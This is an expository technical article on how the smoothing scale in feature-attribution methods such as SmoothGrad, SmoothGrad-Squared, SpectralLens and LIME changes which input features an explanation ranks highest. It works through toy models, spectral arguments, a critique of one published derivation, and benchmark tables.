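# Multi-scale explanation of model predictions: how the smoothing scale changes which features an explanation highlights

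## What scale means in an explanation of a prediction

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input value, or feature, a score for its influence on that prediction. The model is a function f that takes many features, x₁ to x_d, and returns a number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a goldfish or a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. The features may be the pixels of an image, the readings of a sensor over time or the columns of a loan application. Together the scores form an attribution map, usually drawn as a heat map for images.

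A prediction alone does not determine the feature scores that explain it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that d scores must be found from one prediction, so the problem has infinitely many solutions. Every method therefore has to make further choices, and for most methods these include a scale, such as how far from the input to look or how many pixels to treat as one unit. Changing the scale can change which feature scores highest, even when the model stays the same.

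### The gradient and its speckle

The simplest attribution map is the gradient, which lists the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of the output with respect to each of the d features. Each derivative is the limit of the change in the output divided by the change in that feature, as the feature's change shrinks to zero and the other features stay fixed. If a pixel has a derivative of 3, brightening it by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.003.

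A slope describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and using a tiny change is already a choice of scale. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at the input x = 1. The slope there is about 0.034, which makes the feature look nearly irrelevant. Yet taking the feature from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. The small step and the large step give opposite impressions of the feature because the curve has flattened out by x = 1, which is called saturation.

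Gradient maps of image classifiers also look speckled, with bright points scattered over the picture, many of them far from anything a person would call relevant. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered three explanations. The network might really rely on scattered pixels, saturation might be hiding the pixels that matter, or the derivative might fluctuate so sharply over very short distances that its value at any one point means little. To illustrate the third, they gradually changed the pixel values of one photograph by a small amount in a random direction. A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values still changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image.

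Part of the cause is the design of these networks. Many use the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. A network of such units computes a function whose surface is made of flat facets joined at creases, and its gradient jumps at every crease. Downsampling, the step by which a network shrinks an image, adds another pattern to the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates this with a uniform image of 16 by 16 pixels and a filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, which moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel meets only one weight, so one pixel in every block of four gets a gradient of −1 and the other three get +1, although all the pixels are identical.

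Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found the same thing in full-size networks. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the fine-grained content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so learning cannot be the whole cause. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, varied the ReLU instead. They trained otherwise identical networks with a rounded ReLU whose corner they made gradually sharper. The gradient maps grew grainier on average across three image datasets, one of them at two image sizes.

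Muzellec and colleagues call the speckle an artifact, while Mehrpanah and colleagues take it as a sign that the network relies on fine detail. Both results place the speckle in the function f itself, since the derivative is exact in either case. It is less clear how much the speckle matters for changes larger than infinitesimal. To test this, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image, then repeated the prediction after filtering out the gradient's fine detail. The error hardly rose, and it stayed below the error from a shuffled or random gradient. This suggests the speckle carries little information about the effect of those changes, but it doesn't rule out other changes for which the speckle matters. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the matter as uncertain.

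### Averaging with a Gaussian kernel

The usual remedy is to smooth, which means replacing the value at a point with a weighted average of the values around it. The most common weighting is the Gaussian kernel, or bell curve. A point at distance t from the centre gets a weight proportional to exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the kernel. About 68% of the weight falls within one σ of the centre and 95% within two.

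A made-up model with two features, each running from 0 to 1, shows what this does to a ranking:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂)

The output rises steadily with x₁ and oscillates with x₂, completing about eight small waves as x₂ goes from 0 to 1. At x₂ = 0 the derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for x₂, so x₂ ranks far above x₁ by gradient. But no change in x₂ can move the output by more than 0.2, while x₁ can move it by 1.

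Averaging the derivatives over a Gaussian neighbourhood of width σ leaves the score of x₁ at 1, because the slope in x₁ is the same everywhere. The score of x₂ shrinks by the factor exp(−(50σ)²/2).

| Width σ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 5 | x₂ |
| 0.02 | 1 | 3.03 | x₂ |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.22 | x₁ |
| 0.1 | 1 | below 0.0001 | x₁ |

The order flips at a width of about 0.036. Nothing about the model changed between the rows.

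Wide averaging removes fast variation first because the upward and downward slopes nearly cancel once the kernel spans a whole ripple. The slope of a slower wave, sin(5x₂), changes little over the same distance. At σ = 0.05 the slow wave keeps 97% of its slope, and the fast wave keeps 4%. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) uses signal-processing terms to describe the gradient as a high-pass filter and averaging over perturbed inputs as a low-pass filter. Taking a derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency, which is why a ripple of height 0.1 has a slope of 5, and averaging counteracts this amplification. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, does this averaging with random noise.

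### Spatial frequency and function frequency

"Fast variation" can mean two things, and the literature on explanations uses the word "frequency" for both. Spatial frequency is a property of the picture's layout. It measures how quickly pixel values alternate across the image, as they do from light to dark in a photograph of a white picket fence against a dark hedge. Function frequency is a property of the model, and measures how quickly its output fluctuates as one pixel's brightness changes gradually from black to white while every other pixel keeps its value. Spatial frequency also applies to time series, with time points in place of pixels. A table of loan applications has no natural order of columns, so only function frequency applies.

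A model with a low function frequency can have a gradient map that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the reverse is also possible. The small filter in *Smooth Deep Saliency* is linear, so its function frequency is zero, yet its gradient map alternates about as fast as the pixel grid allows. Adding noise to the image and averaging the gradients does not change this pattern, because the gradient is the same at every input. Blurring the finished map would smooth it out. The reverse happens in a model that outputs sin(50m), where m is the mean brightness of the image. Its gradient map gives every pixel the same score, but that score swings between positive and negative as the whole image gets brighter.

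In trained image networks, function frequency and spatial frequency are nevertheless linked. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue, in a theorem they state informally and prove in an appendix, that where neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as in photographs, sharp changes in the network's function appear as fine spatial detail in its gradient map. The result applies only to the high frequencies in both spectra. It helps explain why averaging over noise, which acts on function frequency, so often produces maps that look spatially smoother too. The two frequencies are still different quantities, so a report that a method "removes high frequencies" needs to specify which kind.

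### Where a scale can enter

When noise is added to the input values, as already described, the scale is σ, measured in the same units as the features. It sets how far from the input the averaging extends.

A local fit has a similar kind of scale. LIME, a widely used method, makes altered copies of an input, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, using the coefficients as scores. The scale is set by how quickly the weight falls off with distance, which someone has to choose. As the neighbourhood widens, the coefficients go from approximating the model's slope at the input to describing a trend around it.

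Other methods define scale spatially, within the input itself, by blurring it or splitting it into coarse and fine components. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred image, sharpens it step by step and adds up the model's responses along the way. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also aims to go from coarse to fine, but it splits the image with a matrix decomposition and adds the dominant components first. According to the paper, this orders components by energy, which in natural images tends to match coarse-to-fine order but doesn't have to.

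The size of the hidden region matters for methods that hide parts of the input. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how the prediction changes at each position. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers many areas at random and averages the masks, each weighted by the model's output. It draws every mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it, so a 7 by 7 grid on an image 224 pixels wide has cells 32 pixels wide. Region size mixes the two kinds of frequency. A large patch groups many neighbouring pixels into one unit, which is a spatial effect, but it also moves each pixel all the way to a replacement value, a far larger change than adding a little noise.

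Time series have scales in both the model's input and its output. On the input side, a method can score a whole sensor, a day of readings or a single reading within the window. On the output side, the scale is the lead time, which is how far past the last observation the forecast reaches. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature at each time step and reports separately when in the window a feature acts and how its influence changes with lead time. Smoothing can also be applied across output times. *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* (2026) notes that a symmetric kernel such as the Gaussian then lets later outputs affect the influence assigned to a feature at an earlier time, which may be the wrong assumption where causes act forward in time.

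These settings have different units, and there is no general rule for converting a noise level into a patch size or a time window.

### Faithfulness, baselines and two common scores

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The distinction matters for scale because a smoother map often looks better, which is evidence only of plausibility. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the definition more exact by requiring the scores to predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance. The changes must be of a kind the model's training prepared it for.

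A baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, an average image or a heavily blurred one. Explanation methods start from it or use it to fill in features they remove. If the baseline is black, removing a black pixel changes nothing, so a black object can get no credit.

The deletion score tests a map by removing features from most to least important and recording the model's output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, because a good map should rank the features the prediction depends on first. Suppose an image has four regions and the model gives its class a probability of 0.9. If removing the regions in one map's order lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the area is about 0.29. A map with the reverse order might give 0.85, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, and an area of about 0.66.

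The insertion score instead starts from a baseline and adds features from most to least important. It also takes the area under the curve, but a higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed both scores in this form, deleted features by replacing them with a constant colour and inserted them into a blurred image. They avoided a plain canvas for insertion because an oval patch of the image might look like a balloon on it, and they avoided blurring for deletion because a classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The tests therefore involve a scale too, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion.

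### One prediction, two maps

Explanations of the same prediction often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between such explanations was below 0.5. They also propose that when two maps rest on different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model.

The two-feature example fits this principle. The plain gradient's score of 5 for x₂ correctly predicts the effect of a step of 0.001. The smoothed score of 0.22 is the best linear predictor of the effect of random steps with a typical size of 0.05. Both scores are correct for their own step sizes, but it would be a mistake to use the score of 5 to predict the effect of the larger steps.

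We can't assume that every scale gives a correct explanation. Strong noise or a large grey patch can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's behaviour on them may have little to do with the prediction being explained. People can also read the same map in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the same scores can be taken as forecasts of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out a few important features. It proves that three published criteria of faithfulness can order the same pair of explanations in opposite ways, so anyone who uses a test to choose between two scales has already chosen how to read the scores. When two scales give different maps of one prediction, one map may be wrong, or both may be correct answers to different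 questions.

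## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

Smilkov and colleagues put Gaussian averaging into practice in 2017 with SmoothGrad, and later work on noise in explanations still starts from it. SmoothGrad's smoothing scale is σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

### The SmoothGrad procedure

The method works with the class score S(x), the number a network computes for one class, such as "gazelle", when it receives the image x. It makes n copies of the image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of every copy. It then computes the gradient of the class score at each noisy copy and averages the n gradients pixel by pixel:

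SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

The network itself does not change, and with σ = 0 the result is the plain gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues give σ as a percentage of the range of pixel values, so 10% noise on pixels that run from 0 to 1 means σ = 0.1. They tried several noise levels on five gazelle photographs, with 50 noisy copies each. Noise of 10% to 20% seemed to them to balance the sharpness of the map with keeping the structure of the photograph, though the ideal level depends on the image. More copies made the maps smoother, with little change beyond 50.

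The authors judged all of this by eye, because there was no correct map to compare with. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's highlights more coherent than those of the plain gradient or of Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. The authors conjectured that the speckle comes from sharply fluctuating derivatives, but allowed that noise might instead be acting differently on different textures.

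In a dataset of handwritten digits that are always white, a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs, a ball may be lighter or darker than its background, so the sign depends on the context, and SmoothGrad reports clearer pictures when it uses the absolute value of the gradient. It takes the absolute value after averaging, so gradients of opposite sign cancel first.

### The averaged gradient is the gradient of a smoothed model

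Let u be the smoothed model, whose output at x is the average of the original model's outputs over noisy copies of x:

u(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

If one feature of x increases by a small amount h, the same feature increases by h in every noisy copy. The rate at which u changes is therefore the average of the rates at which f changes at the copies:

(u(x + h) − u(x)) / h = E[(f(x + ε + h) − f(x + ε)) / h]

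As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the derivative of u at x, and each ratio on the right becomes the derivative of f at a noisy copy. This gives

∇u(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the average gradient of the original model over noisy copies of the input. This average equals the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove this for Gaussian noise and use it to bound how much the attribution map can change between nearby inputs. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, extend the result to other ways of weighting the neighbourhood. They also show that the average over n random copies is an unbiased estimate that converges as n grows. Increasing n therefore reduces only the random error, and the noise scale σ determines what the estimate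 converges to.

The last step of the derivation requires the model's output to be continuous. A ReLU network meets this condition, and although its slope changes abruptly at some inputs, a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on one. A decision tree violates the condition because its output jumps at thresholds. Between thresholds the output is constant, so the gradient is zero at almost every noisy copy and SmoothGrad returns zero for every feature, even though the smoothed tree's gradient is generally not zero.

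ReLU networks run into the same problem one derivative higher. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, wanted second derivatives, which measure how pairs of features interact. Between its creases a ReLU network is flat, so averaging its second derivatives gives zero however much noise one adds. They computed the second derivatives of the smoothed model instead, using an extension of a result called Stein's lemma. For first derivatives, the lemma gives

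∇u(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

This version needs only the model's outputs, so it also works when gradients are unavailable. Its right side also gives the slopes of a linear fit to the outputs at the noisy copies, so one form of LIME produces the same scores.

Apart from sampling error, a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of the smoothed model u. The prediction came from f, so how much the map reveals about f depends on how closely u and f agree.

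### A ranking that flips just below the recommended noise

A model like the earlier two-feature one, but with a taller and slower ripple, is simple enough to smooth by hand. Both features again run from 0 to 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.2 sin(20x₂)

Gaussian noise multiplies a sine wave of frequency k by exp(−k²σ²/2), where k is the number that multiplies x inside the sine. With k = 20 this factor is exp(−200σ²), and the smoothed model is

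u(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.2 exp(−200σ²) sin(20x₂)

At x₂ = 0 the score of x₁ is always 1, and the score of x₂ is 4 exp(−200σ²).

| Noise σ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | x₂ |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.43 | x₂ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | x₁ |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.001 | x₁ |

The two scores are equal when exp(−200σ²) = 1/4, which gives σ ≈ 0.083, or 8.3% noise. This is just under the range Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The more influential feature appears to be x₂ at 5% noise but x₁ at 10%. At σ = 0.2 the smoothed model depends almost entirely on x₁, and the map describes that model correctly.

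These are the values for an unlimited number of noisy copies. With 50 copies at σ = 0.1, the score of x₂ has a standard error of about 0.39, because its slope varies between −4 and 4 across copies. Roughly one run in eight would still rank x₂ above x₁. With 256 copies, the average number that Mehrpanah and colleagues used per image in their spectral study, fewer than one run in a hundred would do so. The order of features with close scores may therefore still be unreliable at 50 copies, even if adding more makes little visible difference.

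### Noise variance as diffusion time

The smoothed model also solves an equation from physics. Write t for the noise variance σ² and treat the smoothed output as a function u(x, t) that starts from the original model at t = 0. It then obeys the heat equation:

∂u/∂t = ½ Δu

Here Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u over all features. It is negative at a peak and positive in a dip, so as t grows, peaks sink and dips fill, as hot and cold spots even out along a metal bar. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, state that averaging over Gaussian noise, convolving the model with a Gaussian kernel, and solving the heat equation are equivalent. They fix the time at 1 and put σ² into the equation's coefficient, which gives the same result.

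The ripple in the two-feature model, 0.2 exp(−200t) sin(20x₂), satisfies this relation. Differentiating it once by t multiplies it by −200, which is half the factor of −400 from differentiating it twice by x₂.

Diffusion time can also be understood as the duration of a random walk in which each feature of the input moves independently by standard Brownian motion. After time t, each feature has moved by a random amount with variance t, and u(x, t) is the average output at the end of the walk. A SmoothGrad map at noise σ describes how the starting point affects the expected output after a walk of duration σ². As the duration increases, fine detail around the starting point matters less and the explanation becomes coarser.

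Time, t = σ², is a more natural unit than σ for comparing two settings. Doubling the noise from 10% to 20% quadruples t, from 0.01 to 0.04. A ripple of frequency k decays as exp(−k²t/2), so one that oscillates twice as fast fades in a quarter of the time. Times also add, so smoothing for 0.01 and then for another 0.01 gives the same model as smoothing once for 0.02. An analyst can always compute a coarser model from a finely smoothed one, but going back would require running the heat equation in reverse, which greatly amplifies even tiny errors.

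Diffusion can also raise scores. In Sarpong and Commey's saturated model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the slope at x = 1 is 0.034. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.2 raises it to 0.056, because some of the noisy copies land at lower x, where the curve is steeper. A feature can therefore rise in the ranking as σ grows, even though the model as a whole gets smoother.

Smilkov and colleagues found that training networks on noisy images also gave cleaner maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest. Campbell and colleagues cite a 1995 result that helps explain why. Training on noisy inputs with a squared-error loss is approximately the same as training on clean inputs with an added penalty of σ² times the squared length of the gradient, so the network learns a function with smaller gradients.

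One study retrained a trained network in five rounds to copy its own previous outputs while keeping its slopes small, with each round representing a short step of diffusion. The resulting network approximates the smoothed model in a single evaluation, without sampling, although retraining on one small image dataset took five times as long as training the baseline model. The gradient of such a network should approximate a SmoothGrad map, but the study did not test this, because it aimed to build a classifier that resists deliberate tampering with its inputs and its experiments concern that robustness.

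### What a noise level means for a whole image

Noisy copies of an image, unlike those of a two-dimensional input, rarely lie close to the original. Torop and colleagues point out that in d dimensions Gaussian noise concentrates near a sphere of radius σ√d around the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. With σ = 0.1, nearly every noisy copy therefore lies about 39 units from the original, on a scale where an all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart. SmoothGrad averages gradients over a thin shell at that distance, and points closer to the image contribute almost nothing to the average.

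The effect of smoothing also depends on how far the noise moves the input in the directions the model responds to. In the earlier model sin(50m), where m is the mean brightness of the image, independent noise of σ = 0.1 on every pixel moves m by only about 0.00026, because the changes in individual pixels largely cancel. Averaging therefore reduces the ripple's height by less than 0.01%, and the SmoothGrad map is nearly identical to the plain gradient map. The same noise would almost completely remove a ripple of the same frequency that depended on a single pixel.

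Independent noise removes variation that depends on a few pixel values but largely leaves variation that depends on many pixels changing together. Mehrpanah and colleagues list independent Gaussian noise as a limitation of their framework because it does not reflect how real inputs are distributed.

### The band of function frequencies that noise lets through

The spectral account that Mehrpanah and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2024 generalises the sine example. It breaks the model's output into waves along the value of each pixel, so every frequency in it is a function frequency. Taking the gradient and averaging over noise together multiply a wave of frequency k by

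k exp(−k²σ²/2)

This factor is largest at frequency k = 1/σ and small for slow waves and very fast ones, so it acts as a band-pass filter. The peak is at a frequency of 20 when σ = 0.05 and 10 when σ = 0.1.

Suppose three features each add a ripple of height 0.2 to the output, with frequencies 5, 20 and 80, and the input sits where all three ripples are steepest. The plain gradient gives the features scores of 1, 4 and 16, so the highest-frequency feature ranks first. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.05 changes the scores to 0.97, 2.43 and 0.005, and the middle feature ranks first. At σ = 0.1 the scores are 0.88, 0.54 and nearly zero, and the lowest-frequency feature ranks first. All three features can change the output by the same amount, and which one the map highlights depends only on the noise level.

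Averaging over noise acts as a band-pass filter when comparing waves of equal height, but as a low-pass filter when comparing waves of equal slope. A linear trend such as x₁ keeps its full score at every σ, while the scores of all other effects shrink as σ grows.

Mehrpanah and colleagues show that any noise with a smooth or even a box-shaped distribution eventually suppresses high frequencies, but the suppression need not be steady. With uniform noise between −r and r, which Wang and colleagues tested for images, the score of x₂ in the two-feature model becomes 4 sin(20r)/(20r). This reaches zero at r ≈ 0.157 and is −0.76 at r = 0.2. The score is the slope of the line between the outputs at the two ends of the interval, and at r = 0.2 the output is lower at the right end. Integrated Gradients also uses a box-shaped kernel, running from the input to the baseline, and the spectral paper proves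 that the sign of its scores can depend on how far along that path the averaging extends. A negative score for a pixel therefore does not prove that the pixel counted against the class.

The account concerns function frequency, so it explains why SmoothGrad maps look spatially smoother only if function frequency and spatial frequency are correlated. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that they tend to be. They drew SmoothGrad maps of ResNet50 at three noise levels, coloured the pixels whose sign differed from the map at the highest level, and judged the correlation by eye from the patterns, reporting no measured correlation.

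They also warn against comparing frequencies between images, since a region of clear sky gives low-frequency explanations at many noise levels for reasons that may not apply to the background of a car. The theorem in their later paper with Gamba supports the link better than the pictures do.

### Squaring before averaging

Averaging signed gradients can hide a feature's influence at every value of σ. Suppose x₂ sits on a crest of the ripple, at about 0.079, instead of at 0. The slopes on either side of the crest are equal and opposite, so they cancel at every noise level and x₂ always scores zero, even though moving x₂ can lower the output by as much as 0.4. More generally, Mehrpanah and colleagues explain that with symmetric noise, the averaged gradient captures only the part of the model that is antisymmetric around the input.

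They therefore recommend squaring each gradient value before averaging, a variant known as SmoothGrad-Squared, which had also done well in earlier benchmarks. Squares cannot cancel. To explain how this variant behaves, they extend the band-pass account to it:

average squared gradient ∝ ∫ ω² S(ω) exp(−8π²σ²ω²) dω

Here ω is the function's frequency in cycles per unit, so ω = k/2π, and S(ω) is the strength of the model's variation at that frequency. According to the formula, noise should suppress fast ripples just as it does for signed gradients. The authors use the formula to derive a proposition that the ranking of two pixels can reverse as σ grows, with the pixel that has faster ripples ranking higher at low noise and lower at high noise.

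The two-feature model is a simple test. At x₂ = 0, the slope of a noisy copy in the direction of x₂ is 4 cos(20ε). Its square is 16 cos²(20ε), which equals 8 + 8 cos(40ε). Averaging over the noise gives

8 + 8 exp(−800σ²)

The formula for squared gradients has the same exponential but lacks the constant 8. In the table, the band-pass column is scaled to match the direct calculation at σ = 0. The squared score of x₁ is 1 throughout.

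| Noise σ | x₂, direct calculation | x₂, band-pass formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 9.08 | 2.17 |
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 8.00 | below 0.0001 |

By direct calculation, x₂ never falls below 8, although by the formula it should fall behind x₁ near σ = 0.059. If two ripples have equal height and the input sits at the steepest point of both, the faster one also stays ahead at every σ.

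This happens because an average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. As the noise grows, the average slope with respect to x₂ goes to zero and its variance settles at 8. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore gives high scores to features whose slope fluctuates strongly near the input, although SmoothGrad was meant to remove this fluctuation.

The discrepancy comes from one step in the paper's Appendix A.3. The derivation defines a function g as the gradient convolved with the square root of the noise distribution. It computes the frequency content of g correctly and sums it to get the total energy of g, the integral of g² over all possible inputs. It then equates this total with the average squared gradient around the one input being explained, which is a different quantity. The total energy does not depend on which input is being explained, and for a feature with a constant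 slope of 1 it is infinite, while the average squared slope is 1. Averaging near one input multiplies the gradient by a window around that input, which spreads each frequency over its neighbours but, unlike convolution, does not filter any out.

No assumption stated in the appendix closes this gap. The main assumption is that the model's response to a whole distribution of inputs equals the average of its responses to the single inputs. This assumption holds in the two-feature example, but the formula still fails there. The authors notice that their result is the same for noise concentrated at any single point. They call this counterintuitive and attribute it to placing the origin at the input.

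The account of signed gradients is unaffected because it follows from the convolution identity. Mehrpanah and colleagues restate the band-pass filter for raw gradients in their 2025 follow-up and refer readers to the earlier paper for squared gradients.

Under squared gradients, σ can still change the ranking, but sometimes in the opposite direction. With x₂ on its crest, its average squared slope is 8 − 8 exp(−800σ²). This starts at zero and overtakes the score of x₁ at σ ≈ 0.013, so more noise raises the rank of the rippling feature. In real networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues show SmoothGrad-Squared maps that change visibly with σ and generally get smoother. Their explanation, the removal of a frequency band, can't be right as stated. Heavy noise may instead mask the fine texture so that the network stops responding to it, but this would need a separate test.

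They also measured how much the maps at other noise levels differed from the map at zero noise for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The size of the difference had no clear relation to how uncertain the classifier's prediction was, so a confident prediction does not indicate that its explanation will stay similar across noise levels.

### Choosing a noise level, or averaging over many

Since different values of σ give different maps, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two ways to avoid an arbitrary choice. One is a rule for picking a single best σ. It treats the frequency band that σ lets through and the model's own frequency content as two vectors, and picks the σ that maximizes their cosine similarity. In practice, this means computing the average squared gradient at several noise levels, multiplying each result by σ^(5/2) and taking the level with the largest product. The rule can set σ for a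 dataset, an image or a single pixel.

This rule depends on the formula for squared gradients and assumes that the similarity has a single peak. The two-feature model has no peak, because its squared scores level off at 1 and 8, so multiplying them by σ^(5/2) gives products that keep growing. For ResNet50 the authors find peaks, presumably because the network's gradients weaken once noise swamps the image. Two analysts who follow the rule will then choose the same σ and get the same map, apart from sampling error. Without the formula, though, there is no reason to think that this σ yields the most information about the model.

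Their other proposal, SpectralLens, averages the SmoothGrad-Squared maps with equal weight over all noise levels from zero to a maximum. This replaces the choice of one σ with a choice of range and weights. To set the maximum, they tracked the classifier's uncertainty as the noise increased. Uncertainty should keep rising until the classifier is guessing, but on ImageNet it eventually began to fall, and on Food101, a dataset of food photographs, it levelled off well below the uncertainty of a guess. They put the maximum just before this happened. They suspect that beyond it the noisy images are unlike anything in the training data and that their large pixel values make the network overconfident.

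A companion map called ArgLens records, for each pixel, the noise level at which its squared score is highest. The authors interpret a low value as a sign that the pixel affects the prediction through high, fragile frequencies. In one of their examples, a dog's nose was lower in frequency than the rest of its head, and they suggest that the nose is a more stable feature for the network.

The ripple in x₂ casts doubt on this reading, because its ArgLens value depends on where the input sits on the wave as well as on the wave's frequency. At x₂ = 0, the ripple's squared score is highest without noise, so ArgLens would mark it as high-frequency. On the crest, the squared score is highest at the maximum noise, so ArgLens would mark the same ripple as low-frequency.

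The benchmark results do not depend on the derivation. The main tests measured deletion scores (lower is better) by removing single pixels from 10,000 ImageNet validation images. ViT-B/16 in the table is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, signed | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, 10% noise | 0.157 | 0.209 |
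| SmoothGrad-Squared, best σ per image | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

On ResNet50, neither remedy beats the squared version with ordinary 10% noise, and the best-σ rule does worse than even the signed average. On the transformer, both remedies clearly do better, and the best-σ rule also improves the insertion score from 0.375 to 0.412. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the trend on the transformer as very similar to that on ResNet50, but the deletion scores of the two remedies show the opposite trend. On Food101, they report that choosing σ per image adapted well to the dataset and could improve performance. The best-scoring noise setting therefore seems to depend on the network and the data. They say they meant the scores as a check on their theory, not as a ranking of methods.

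The comparison between signed and squared gradients mixes two effects, because squaring before averaging both discards the sign and adds the variance of the gradient across the noisy copies. The signed methods ranked pixels by the averaged gradient with its sign reversed. The comparison did not include the absolute value of the averaged gradient, which Smilkov and colleagues had preferred for photographs. Including it could separate the two effects.

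## The width of the neighbourhood in LIME and Shapley explanations

SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients, but many models of tabular data, such as random forests, have no useful gradients. LIME and Shapley values can still explain these models because they use only the model's outputs. In this section, the smoothing scale is the width σ of a kernel, which sets how much points further from an input affect its explanation.

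### LIME as a weighted linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For a prediction at x, it fits a linear function g, whose coefficients are the feature scores, to the outputs of the model f at samples z. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

with the weights

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the sample and the input. A sample at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ gets 0.02. To keep the explanation short, LIME also limits the number of features in g or penalises large coefficients.

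In most versions, g takes a simplified form of the input. For text, this form records which words are present. For tables, the software by default divides each feature into four bins and records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse this default in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* and show that a coefficient can cancel to zero at certain widths. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), notes that even small changes in width alter the size of the coefficients, so a score of 0.3 at one width is not comparable with 0.3 at another.

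### Why a very small width fails

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on a public dataset of wines and used LIME without binning to explain the same wine at three kernel widths. At σ = 0.75, which they give as the default, LIME ranked four features. At σ = 100 their order changed. At σ = 0.1 every coefficient was zero, although a narrower kernel should give a more local explanation and, in the limit, the gradient.

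The zeros arise because LIME draws its samples without regard to σ and only afterwards weights them. Suppose it scales the 13 wine features to a standard deviation of 1 and samples around the input with that spread. A typical sample lies at a squared distance of 13 from the input, so at σ = 0.1 its weight is exp(−1300), which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Even the closest of 5,000 samples would typically have a weight near 10⁻⁸⁷. The input itself has a weight of 1, so LIME is fitting a line to a single point. At σ = 100 a typical weight is 0.999, and LIME fits one line to the whole sample.

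A line of any slope can pass through a single point, so the penalty on large coefficients would explain why LIME gives a slope of zero. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) suggests that a similar effect may occur in the text version at small widths. The effect can be calculated for a one-feature model f(x) = bx, with 5,000 samples at distance 1 from the input x = 0, half on each side, and a penalty equal to the squared coefficient. The fitted slope is b × W/(W + 1), where W is the total weight of the samples.

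| Width σ | Total weight W | Share of the true slope recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,839 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 9.7 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 7% |
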